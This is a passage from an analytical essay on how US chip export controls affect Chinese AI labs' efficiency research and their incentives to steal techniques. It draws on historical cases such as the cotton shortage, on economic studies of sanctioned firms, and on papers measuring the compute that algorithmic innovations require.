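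To see why the share matters, suppose a lab has a fixed number of researchers, the elasticity is 0.5, and the lab's output is 2*E*/(1 + *E*), where *E* is its effective compute.

| Effective compute | Output | Gain from 0.1 more units of compute | Gain from 10% better efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.002 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.016 |

At 10 units, the lab has more compute than its researchers can use well. Cutting its compute to 1 unit makes a 10% efficiency gain about three times as valuable. Cutting it further, to 0.1 units, reverses almost all of that increase because the lab has so few chips left for the technique to improve, even though extra compute is worth more than at either higher level. A moderate shortage may therefore encourage efficiency research, while a severe one discourages it. Scarcity affects the value of a stolen technique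 in the same way, since a technique's origin doesn't change how much it improves efficiency.

Acemoglu found that scarcity encourages innovation most reliably when the innovation moves work from the scarce input to another one, as when machines replace workers. A lab short of compute might do this by paying experts to write training examples instead of generating them with a large model.

But the extra innovation may not make up for the shortage that caused it. In one of Acemoglu's examples, a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5 and roughly halves employment. Firms respond with more labour-saving technology, yet total output may still fall.

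The claim that export controls "backfired" can mean that Chinese labs are now better off than they would have been with free access to chips, which is much harder to defend than the claim that they innovated more. Acemoglu points out that regulation can't raise the profits of a single firm that was already maximising them. A lab with plenty of chips can use any compute-saving method that a lab with few chips would use. An industry as a whole can still gain, because firms invest too little in new methods when others can copy them and take some of the benefit. Scarcity could therefore help Chinese labs as a group if they share what they discover, although US labs also gain access to any discoveries they publish.

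### What British inventors did without American cotton

Hanlon studied a real, sudden shortage. In 1860 Britain's cotton mills bought 77% of their raw cotton from the United States and 17% from India. The American Civil War, which began in April 1861, and the Union's naval blockade cut off much of the American supply. The mills turned to Indian cotton, which existing machines handled badly because it was dirtier, had shorter fibres and held its small seeds tightly.

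Hanlon compared British patents for 22 types of preparation and spinning machinery between 1855 and 1876. Three types addressed the main problems with Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; machines that open and clean the fibres; and carding machines, which remove dirt. Their share of the patents was 4–6% before the war, rose above 15% during it, and was back at 6% by 1867. Patenting in these three types roughly tripled during the war relative to the other 19. Patents whose owners later paid to renew them also increased, which suggests that the inventors weren't just filing trivial ideas, although the statistical evidence for this increase is weaker.

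The patents led to working machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer that had apparently not made gins before the war, went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted about 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and 15.5–17.9% by 1866–68. These estimates are rough because they rest on the assumption that the switch to Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste at the start of the war. For other cotton, which was mostly American, waste stayed at about 10%.

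So British inventors made Indian cotton, the substitute, more usable rather than finding ways to get much more yarn out of scarce American cotton. Prices fit this account. The price of Indian cotton at first fell relative to that of American cotton, then returned to its pre-war relative level while Indian cotton was still abundant. The relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, whose markets were too small to interest inventors, did not recover in this way during the shortage.

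For a Chinese AI lab, the nearest equivalent of Indian cotton is the hardware it can still get, including Huawei's chips and the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. If Hanlon's findings carry over, labs would develop better software for those chips and training methods that work around their defects. Algorithms that save compute on any chip would be like machines that waste less American cotton, and Hanlon found little sign of such machines. The distinction is less clear in AI, because a method designed for chips with slow connections may also save compute on better ones.

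Some evidence points to the same shift in China. The controls spurred Chinese governments and companies to develop domestic chips and led buyers to use more of them, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, though CSIS acknowledges that no comprehensive data exist. The controls also can't explain all of the effort, because China had published targets for replacing foreign chips in 2015, three years before the recent series of US controls began, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

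The cotton shortage differed from the chip shortage in ways that matter for invention. India could expand its supply, and its share of British cotton consumption rose from 7% in 1860 to 59% in 1862. Huawei's output is still a few per cent of Nvidia's, so there are fewer chips on which to use any improvement. Expectations also differed. By 1862 some observers thought that American cotton would stay scarce long after the war, which gave inventors a reason to invest. Chinese labs, by contrast, have seen the US government tighten the rules several times and then reopen a route to the H200.

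The most important difference is that an AI lab needs the scarce input, compute, to invent more efficient methods, whereas a manufacturer needed very little cotton to design a gin. Even with better machines, British mills' output fell by as much as half.

### What Chinese firms did under earlier controls

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that US controls can increase innovation in China. Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 rule that restricted exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The US government had proposed to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18, so they could compare firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Their research and development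 spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%.

Chinese companies that had supplied the restricted products to these firms increased their patent applications in related technologies by 361%, while their other patenting did not change significantly. Their invention concentrated on the substitute, as it had with Indian cotton. The importing firms, by contrast, patented more in both related and unrelated areas, so they weren't simply trying to copy what they had lost. In AI, the suppliers would correspond to Huawei and the importing firms to the labs.

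Studies disagree on whether the Entity List raised Chinese firms' R&D spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listings raised firms' R&D spending relative to their size by 16.58% in the following year, partly because the firms received government subsidies and took more risks. The extra spending had little or even a negative effect on the firms' innovation output. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds no increase in R&D spending, using data from 2015 to 2022. Chen, in *US sanctions boost China’s R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields*, reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies that found a 52.9% rise in R&D investment in the sanctioned sectors and a significant rise in the cost of innovation.

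CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* covers thirty leading semiconductor companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls raised their R&D spending by 68% over two years, while unaffected companies raised theirs by 27%. But these were chip companies in the United States and allied countries. The controls reduced their customer base but didn't restrict their supplies, so their behaviour doesn't show how a firm responds when it can't get an input. CSIS suggests that they spent more because the AI boom was increasing demand for their products. The study's patent figures, a 21% rise for affected companies and 12% for the others, cover only the period after the United States restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. Patents filed after October 2022 were not yet available because offices publish them 18 months after filing.

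None of these studies measures how efficiently Chinese labs use compute. R&D spending can rise just because research has become more expensive, as when a lab pays smugglers' prices for chips. Patent counts are a poor measure of the size of each improvement, and they omit algorithms that labs keep secret. They also combine algorithms with chip designs and everything else that firms patent. To test the hypothesis directly, a researcher would need to know how much compute Chinese labs use to reach a given performance, and how much they would have used if chips had been plentiful.

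### Invention uses compute too

Anthropic argues that scarcity slows efficiency research. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it." Labs find improvements by running experiments, so in Anthropic's view a lab with more compute finds more improvements and applies each one to more chips.

An improvement that multiplies compute can still reduce a lab's need for chips, so that part of the argument is inconclusive. The argument that discovery takes compute is stronger, and it has no counterpart in the history of cotton. Epoch AI reports that labs use most of their compute for experiments, which they would be unlikely to do if thinking alone were enough. This doesn't show how much progress a lab loses with fewer chips, because a lab with less compute would drop its least promising experiments first. If discoveries grew with the square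 root of experiment compute, a lab with a tenth of the compute would still make almost a third as many. The loss would be greater for ideas that a lab can test only in large models.

Anthropic supports this part of its case more with reasoning than with measurement. It also expects the link between compute and discovery to strengthen as AI models do more of the research. A lab short of chips can now pay human researchers to devise and program new methods. AI models would need compute to do the same work, so the shift would take away one of the few advantages such a lab has.

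### Start-ups and risky designs

RAND disputes the idea that scarcity drives innovation, because the field's leaders are companies that have spent over $500 million on AI chips, not start-ups with little compute. It adds that every lab works within a budget and already has reason to economise. US labs released small, cheap models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku without facing export controls.

This is a good argument against the view that a shortage is enough to produce innovation, but a weaker one against the claim that a shortage changes what a strong lab works on. Start-ups usually lack money, data and experienced staff as well as chips, while DeepSeek had plenty of money and a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips from before the controls. A lab can also use compute well without leading the field. A start-up could get twice as much from each chip as Google and still build worse models because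 it has so few chips. The right comparison would be between the same lab with and without a shortage, which nobody can observe.

Epoch AI describes how a compute shortage might lead to more efficient methods. Labs with little compute have reason to try risky designs that could greatly reduce how much they need. Leading labs may prefer methods they already trust, because their training runs are many times larger, so a failed run costs many times more.

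The size of the run can't be the whole explanation. If both labs put a third of their compute into a training run, a failed run loses each of them a third, and the lab with fewer chips finds the loss harder to replace. The smaller lab has more reason to gamble because safe methods may leave it short of its goal. In the earlier example, a lab has 5 units of effective compute and wants a capability that requires 12. A reliable 1.5x efficiency gain would bring it only to 7.5, but a design with a one-in-five chance of tripling efficiency could bring it to 15. A lab with 20 units has no need to take that risk. The Entity List study's finding that sanctioned firms took more risks fits this explanation, although the study covers firms in general rather than AI labs.

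Epoch AI still expects labs with the most compute to make more of the important discoveries. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with compute) and reasoning models. Both companies can also afford the most sought-after researchers. Their record fits Anthropic's view that discovery takes compute, but it covers only the most famous breakthroughs. Labs with few chips may do better at finding many smaller efficiency gains, which get less attention and matter more to them.

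### The incentives to steal and to invent

A high shadow price of compute makes any compute-saving technique more valuable, but it affects the cost of inventing one differently from the cost of stealing one. Suppose a research programme uses 1,000 chip-days of experiments to find a technique that frees 10% of the compute in a lab's later work. A lab with 50,000 chip-days of later work saves 5,000, for a net gain of 4,000. A lab with 5,000 chip-days of later work saves only 500, half of what the programme used. A higher shadow price doesn't make the programme worthwhile for the smaller lab, because it raises the value of the chip-days used and the chip-days saved equally.

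Now suppose the smaller lab could steal the technique at a cost of $200,000, including the risk of getting caught. If a chip-day is worth $100 to the lab, the theft saves only $50,000 and isn't worthwhile. If controls raise the shadow price to $1,000, the same theft saves $500,000. The cost of stealing stays the same because hiring a rival's employee or breaking into its network takes hardly any AI chips. Testing the stolen technique might take 100 chip-days, which would reduce the saving to $400,000, still more than the theft costs.

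Scarcity therefore favours theft over invention when the invention relies on experiments, but not when it relies mainly on people. If researchers could find the same technique for $200,000 in salaries and almost no compute, a higher shadow price of compute would make their work just as attractive as the theft, without the legal risk. We should expect labs that are short of chips to put more effort into things they can test with little compute, such as faster code for the chips they have, and to become more interested in other people's results where testing takes a lot of compute.

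Labs can also share the burden of experiments. If five labs with 5,000 chip-days each used the same technique, they would save 2,500 chip-days in total, more than the 1,000 that the experiments would use. But each lab would do best if another lab ran the experiments, so this works only if some lab publishes its methods for reasons of its own.

Epoch AI notes that copying mainly helps a lab catch up. A lab that wants to lead therefore has to do its own research even when stealing is cheaper, while one content to stay a few months behind has much less reason to do so.

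### When a lab's own research makes stolen knowledge redundant

A lab that does its own research can make better use of what it steals, for the reasons Cohen and Levinthal gave, but it may also have less need to steal. Which effect is larger depends on how much the stolen technique overlaps with what the lab already has. If a lab has found a technique worth 1.5x and steals a different one worth 2x, and the gains multiply, it becomes three times as efficient as it would be with neither. If both techniques remove the same bottleneck, such as the memory a model needs for long texts, the stolen one may add little.

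A lab that learns of a technique it would have found itself in three months gains three months' use of it and avoids the experiments it had left to run. Labs should often be this close to finding a technique themselves, because US and Chinese researchers start from the same published papers and often try similar ideas. News of failed experiments can also be more useful to a busy research lab than to an idle one, because the busy lab might have been about to run the same experiments.

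If scarcity leads Chinese labs to focus on experiments that need little compute and on their own hardware, their discoveries should overlap least with what US labs learn from very large experiments. Stolen results from those large experiments would remain useful even to a Chinese lab with an excellent research record. US labs' tricks for speeding up code on Nvidia chips would be less useful to it, since its own engineers have had strong reasons to find them.

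## What experiments and published papers show about the compute that efficiency techniques need

Researchers have tried to measure two quantities that affect whether a chip shortage favours stealing techniques or inventing them. One is the compute a lab needs before a technique starts to help, which determines how much a lab with few chips would gain from stealing it. The other is the compute needed to find the technique and confirm that it works, which determines whether that lab could have developed it independently.

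### Techniques that save more at larger scale

Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, language models would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions produced that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The researchers first ran ablation experiments, removing one technique at a time from a model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well (the technique's compute-equivalent gain). Their model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), tiny by current standards. They measured performance by loss, a score that is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next piece of text. Most techniques made little difference. A newer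 formula for the artificial neurons gave a gain of 1.17x, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44x. The largest of these gains, 1.87x, came from rescaling the signal before each layer instead of after it.

The gains also did not multiply when techniques were combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that lacked four of the newer techniques. Separate ablations implied that the modern version would be about 3.5 times as efficient, but the measured difference was 1.33x, or 2.7x when they compared individual training runs instead of fitted curves. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. A lab that steals several small improvements may therefore get much less than the product of their reported gains.

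Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that dominated language modelling before 2017. To reach a loss of 5.3, the Transformer needed about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. The Transformer is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute.

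### From small models to large ones

The experiments covered Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. The final runs took three days on eight old Nvidia V100 chips. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest loss that any model achieved with a given amount of compute and fitted a curve to those points:

*L* = 1.9 + *A* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

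Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and 1.9 is Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the loss that even the best possible model would have, since text is never fully predictable. *A* sets the height of the curve and α sets how steeply it falls. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9 for a modern Transformer and 14% for an LSTM. The two Transformers have nearly the same α, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer techniques as worth about the same at every scale.

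They extended the curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for the compute of a leading model in 2023. At that scale, moving from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a gain of 352x. The Chinchilla correction, which improved how labs divided compute between model size and training data, gives another 3.7x. Other techniques, including mixture of experts, together give another 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, well below 22,000x.

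The first two changes are both scale-dependent, and they account for 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms, the usual way to divide up gains that multiply. An earlier version of the paper put the total for the same years at 6,930x and the share of the two changes at 91% by 2025. The later version roughly halved the total but reached nearly the same conclusion about which changes mattered.

The total is uncertain because a small error in α becomes a large one when extrapolated this far. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. A cruder version of the test gave a range of 17x to 2,160,000x. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every case.

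For small models, progress has been much slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better algorithms might have made a model trained with 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP only 20 times more efficient. The steady improvement in computer chips described by Moore's law would have given a 32-fold gain over the same period.

### What a tenth of the compute changes

On the fitted curves, the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute *C* grows in proportion to *C*<sup>0.093/0.067</sup>, or about *C*<sup>1.39</sup>. The gain from using the Transformer, measured as the ratio of the two amounts of compute, therefore grows as *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, so a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute gets about 41% of the rival's gain.

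Suppose a US lab has 10 units of compute and a secret technique that gives it a 10x efficiency gain, while a Chinese lab has 1 unit. The US lab leads by 100 to 1 in effective compute. If the Chinese lab steals the technique and it works equally well at every scale, the lead falls to 10 to 1. If the technique depends on scale as strongly as the Transformer did, the Chinese lab gains only 4.1x and the lead falls to about 24 to 1. Varying the difference between the exponents by a quarter gives a lead of between about 18 to 1 and 34 to 1.

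A weaker technique might be useless to the smaller lab. If it gives the US lab a gain of 2x and depends on scale in the same way, the Chinese lab would get about 0.8x, so it would do better to keep its old method than to use the stolen one. On these curves, a technique has to give the larger lab a gain of at least 2.4x before a lab with a tenth of the compute benefits from it.

The gain from the Chinchilla correction also grows with compute. Under a formula derived by Gundlach and colleagues, it is about 1.2x at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, 3.4x at 10<sup>22</sup> and 7.3x at 10<sup>23</sup>. A lab restricted to small training runs would therefore have lost little efficiency by ignoring the correction.

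Every leading lab has used the Transformer for years, so these results don't imply that it is widening the gap between US and Chinese labs today. If two labs both use Transformers and one has ten times as much compute, the difference is still tenfold when measured in Transformer compute. Scale dependence affects the value of theft only for techniques that one side still lacks.

Estimates of yearly progress depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2x. The design is the same throughout, so a rival already using it would have no new technique to steal. If much of the measured progress since 2017 is of this kind, a lab whose methods are a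 year out of date is missing less than the yearly figures suggest.

### Better data and newer techniques

Epoch AI finds the argument plausible but doubts that one set of experiments can support it. In the earlier version it examined, the LSTM runs all used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from these to more than 100,000 times as much compute, and scale dependence might itself change over that range. Another weakness is that engineers have spent years learning how to tune Transformers, while the LSTM settings came from a limited search. Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough one might have found settings that scale better.

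Better training data is the main rival explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that labs have gained most from replacing raw web pages with carefully processed and often machine-generated text. He sees signs that algorithms themselves, including reinforcement learning and new designs at DeepSeek and Google, have begun to contribute more. Epoch AI gives both explanations some weight. It notes that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent techniques can't easily explain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but they estimate from other studies that most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The developers of one newer dataset, however, claim a tenfold gain.

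Existing models provide too little data to show whether algorithmic progress is faster at some scales of compute than at others. The statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes the same rate at 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, because too few models had known compute to test for a difference.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. They count mixture of experts as a fixed gain of 2x. Forethought cites two later papers in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7x at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other 20x at 10<sup>20</sup>. Those estimates are hard to reconcile, so the direction is more believable than the amounts. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning works poorly below a certain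 scale, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before it can learn from its successes, but it acknowledges that nobody has measured this cleanly.

Data filtering, by contrast, may help less as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing poor-quality text helps when compute is limited, but that a lab with enough compute does best to filter nothing. If so, a filtering method could be worth more to a lab short of chips than to the lab with more compute that developed it. Filtering is the clearest candidate for a technique that closes part of a compute gap, although a US lab with very large training runs would also have less reason to develop filtering methods.

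Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would work better than people had thought, because algorithms improve more slowly for anyone who stays below the limit. It also concludes that efforts to hold back algorithmic progress would work less well while compute keeps growing, because large experiments make good ideas obvious. For example, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so researchers with enough chips would almost certainly notice it. By the same reasoning, rivals who can't run experiments of that size should be the least likely to rediscover a US lab's secrets independently.

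### The compute behind published innovations

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured more directly how much compute it takes to discover new techniques, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, and added up the operations in the experiments from the paper that introduced each one. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some innovations need many chips for a short time. For example, ways of splitting a model across machines take very few operations to test but are only useful on a large cluster.

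Most of the innovations needed little compute. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 at peak speed could repeat them in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, many of them because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

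Barnett estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more operations than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible if researchers were limited to eight H100s. He concluded that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries because those countries probably have enough hardware for current research.

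But compute requirements are rising. Among innovations that used a meaningful number of operations, that number grew about 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the computing power of the hardware used grew about 2.1x a year. Computing power per dollar improves by only about 1.3x a year, so researchers have also been spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks limits at those levels might slow progress.

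DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 A100s is about three times as powerful as that. Running at a third of its peak speed, it could supply 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 11 days, enough for the experiments behind one such innovation. If the lab used the cluster for nothing else, it could run the experiments for about 33 in a year. Whether 33 is enough depends on how many attempts fail for each that succeeds, and Barnett's figures don't include failed attempts.

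The most serious limitation of his catalogue, which he discusses openly, is that published papers describe the experiments that worked, so his totals are a lower bound on the compute that researchers actually used. The compute required could be lower than his totals, since researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to limit their use. The totals also omit later work by other teams to check that an innovation still helps in larger models. The catalogue also excludes the methods a thief would want, which are the unpublished ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

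Counting innovations also treats them as equally important, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to two, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer would easily have met both of Barnett's limits, but the Chinchilla correction, which came out of a series of very large training runs, would almost certainly have failed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a reason besides expense why the correction took so long to find: it made little difference until training runs became huge, and researchers found it soon after that.

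### Advances that show up only in large models

Henry Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab come to nearly the opposite view of export controls in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). They divided techniques into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help only large models, and tested several on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters.

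*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5x, while the compute-dependent ones had no effect or made the small model slightly worse. The compute-dependent techniques all changed the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. One of them, multi-query attention, saves memory, which hardly matters in a small model but matters a lot in a large one.

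Drawing on other studies, Josephson estimates the efficiency gain from the largest compute-dependent advances at 10x to 50x or more, and he suggests that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. He concludes that export controls will slow progress by making major breakthroughs harder to find and check, while smaller improvements continue.

Josephson's experiments support only part of his claim. His team tested techniques at one small scale and took its figures for large gains at large scale from published papers. Nearly all of the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, but the Transformer is a poor example of an advance that researchers can't see in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, most of it from the change of architecture, and the Transformer's inventors needed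 only one machine. The Transformer's gain grew with scale but was already obvious at small scale. Multi-query attention and the Chinchilla correction fit Josephson's description much better.

Scale dependence can therefore affect a lab short of chips in two ways. When a technique's gain is visible in small models and grows with scale, the lab can find the technique itself but will benefit less from it than a lab with more compute. If the gain appears only in large models, the lab may reject the technique after a small test and never learn of its mistake. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms hurt performance at small scale but would help at larger scale.

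The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that labs can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though very few organisations can run experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that what counts as small has changed. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small beside a leading lab's final training run but would have been enormous a few years ago. He thinks leading labs can learn most of what they need to know from experiments of this middling size. Several Chinese labs could also run a few such experiments, so on his account the controls would limit how many ideas they can test more than whether they can test any.

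### What labs spend on experiments

AI companies' financial accounts include spending on failed experiments, which published papers leave out. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) took figures for research and development compute spending from the documents that two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, from the number of operations used to train each released model and the likely price and efficiency of the chips.

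| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | About $190 million |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | About $110 million |

"Everything else" includes failed and successful experiments, models that the companies never released, and the generation of synthetic training data, so it overstates the cost of looking for new techniques. Because the figures measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, experiments' share of the actual operations would be somewhat lower. MiniMax's share for final runs depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo models.

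Even so, the proportions are lopsided enough to show that Barnett's totals miss most of what labs spend. In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about 24 times as much as Zhipu AI and about 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything besides final runs. The leaders' budgets have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, although that includes the cost of serving users.

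Denain and Wu expected labs behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final training runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but Zhipu AI's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

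A lab with few chips and many researchers might need fewer experiments if it designs them more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers. The higher it is, the more easily researchers can replace compute. They wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips, but the estimate also matters for Chinese labs.

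Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If labs responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

They then tried a second model, which assumes researchers need experiments nearly as large as the largest current models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily make experiments cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

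The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers matters a great deal to a lab short of chips. Suppose that the two initially contribute equally to research, and that controls cut a lab's compute to a tenth. With an elasticity of 2.58, its research effort falls to about 46% of the original level, and it could return to that level with two and a half times as many researchers, which it might be able to afford at DeepSeek's salaries. With an elasticity of 0, research effort falls to 10%, and hiring more researchers would not help.

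We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that research uses several times as much compute as final training runs. A wrong ratio would not in itself bias the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but it differs between companies and may well have changed over time. This is a particular problem for the second model, which depends on how many large experiments a lab can run. Under a fixed ratio, that number is the same for every lab at all times, so the data contain no variation in it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

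The question was still open a year later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, which would hold back research if better AI models and experiments are strong complements.

### Cheap to propose, expensive to confirm

Barnett and Josephson disagree about export controls largely because they consider the compute used at different stages of developing a technique. Barnett counts the compute used in the paper that first proposed the technique, while Josephson focuses on the compute needed to confirm that it helps in a large model. Denain and Wu's figures also include the compute used on all the ideas that failed.

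Suppose a lab tests 100 ideas in small models, using 1 unit of compute for each. It then tests the best ten in medium-sized models, using 10 units each, and the best two in large models, using 100 units each. One of those two works. The search has used 400 units, but only 111 went to the successful idea, and a paper that reported only its tests in small and medium-sized models would count 11. A catalogue of such papers would greatly understate the compute needed for innovation.

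Suppose a second lab can spare only 150 units. It can run all 100 small tests and half of the medium-sized ones, so it may well come up with the best idea, but it lacks the compute to confirm it. It must then either risk a final training run on an unproven technique or stay with what it knows. Export controls that leave a lab in this position limit its ability to tell which techniques are worth using, though, as Barnett found, they hardly affect its ability to propose them.

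Good extrapolation reduces the compute needed to confirm that a technique works at scale. Whitfill and Wu point out that a lab able to predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute of one large experiment. But extrapolation can be unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates of the total efficiency gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x after a modest change to the scaling exponents, and they were extrapolating from models far smaller than a well-funded lab would use. A lab needs much less precision to choose between two designs, but it does need to know which one improves faster with scale.

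### What a stolen result saves

If the second lab steals the knowledge of which of the 100 ideas worked, it can skip most of the search. Repeating only the large test uses 100 units of compute instead of 400, which is within the lab's budget. If the lab trusts the result, it doesn't need to run any experiments. Knowing which idea worked saves many times the compute that the published record suggests the idea required, and most of the saving comes from tests that the second lab couldn't have run.

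So knowing that a technique worked in a large model may be more valuable than having a description of it. Researchers at a Chinese lab may already have thought of the technique or read about it in a paper, along with dozens of others that look equally promising. They don't know that this one worked, but an employee of the lab that tested it could tell them in a sentence. A list of techniques that failed at large scale would also save them compute.

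The measurements behind a leading lab's scaling curves could be even more useful to a thief than a single stolen technique, because the thief could use them to judge its own new ideas from small experiments. It could also use them to check whether a stolen technique is worthwhile at its own scale, which it couldn't tell just from knowing that the technique worked for a US lab with ten times the compute. The curves would transfer imperfectly if the two labs used different data, because the fitted exponents depend partly on the training text.

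Denain and Wu's figures give a rough upper limit on these savings. If Zhipu AI had known in advance everything it learned from its other R&D compute, it could at best have released the same models for 12.3% of what it spent, an eightfold saving. For MiniMax, the limit is a little over fourfold. The real savings would be smaller, because some of that compute produced training data that the final models needed, and because a lab has to adapt what it learns to its own chips and code.

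## What Chinese labs developed under the controls, and why

DeepSeek has published nearly all of its main techniques, so outsiders can work out what each one saves and ask why the company developed it. If a technique makes up for something the export controls took away, the controls probably caused it. But DeepSeek also had reasons to economise that every lab shares, such as the cost of serving users, and it took some of its methods from other people's papers. In those cases, the chip shortage may only have made the company try harder or sooner.

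We can't compare DeepSeek's work before and after the controls because the hedge fund High-Flyer founded the company in 2023, after the first chip rules took effect. Evidence of the controls' effect has to come from the techniques themselves and from comparisons with other labs.

### Mixture of experts and the H800's slower links

DeepSeek's V3, a mixture-of-experts model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). In all but the first three of its 61 layers, a router scores 256 groups of parameters, called experts, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One more expert processes every token.

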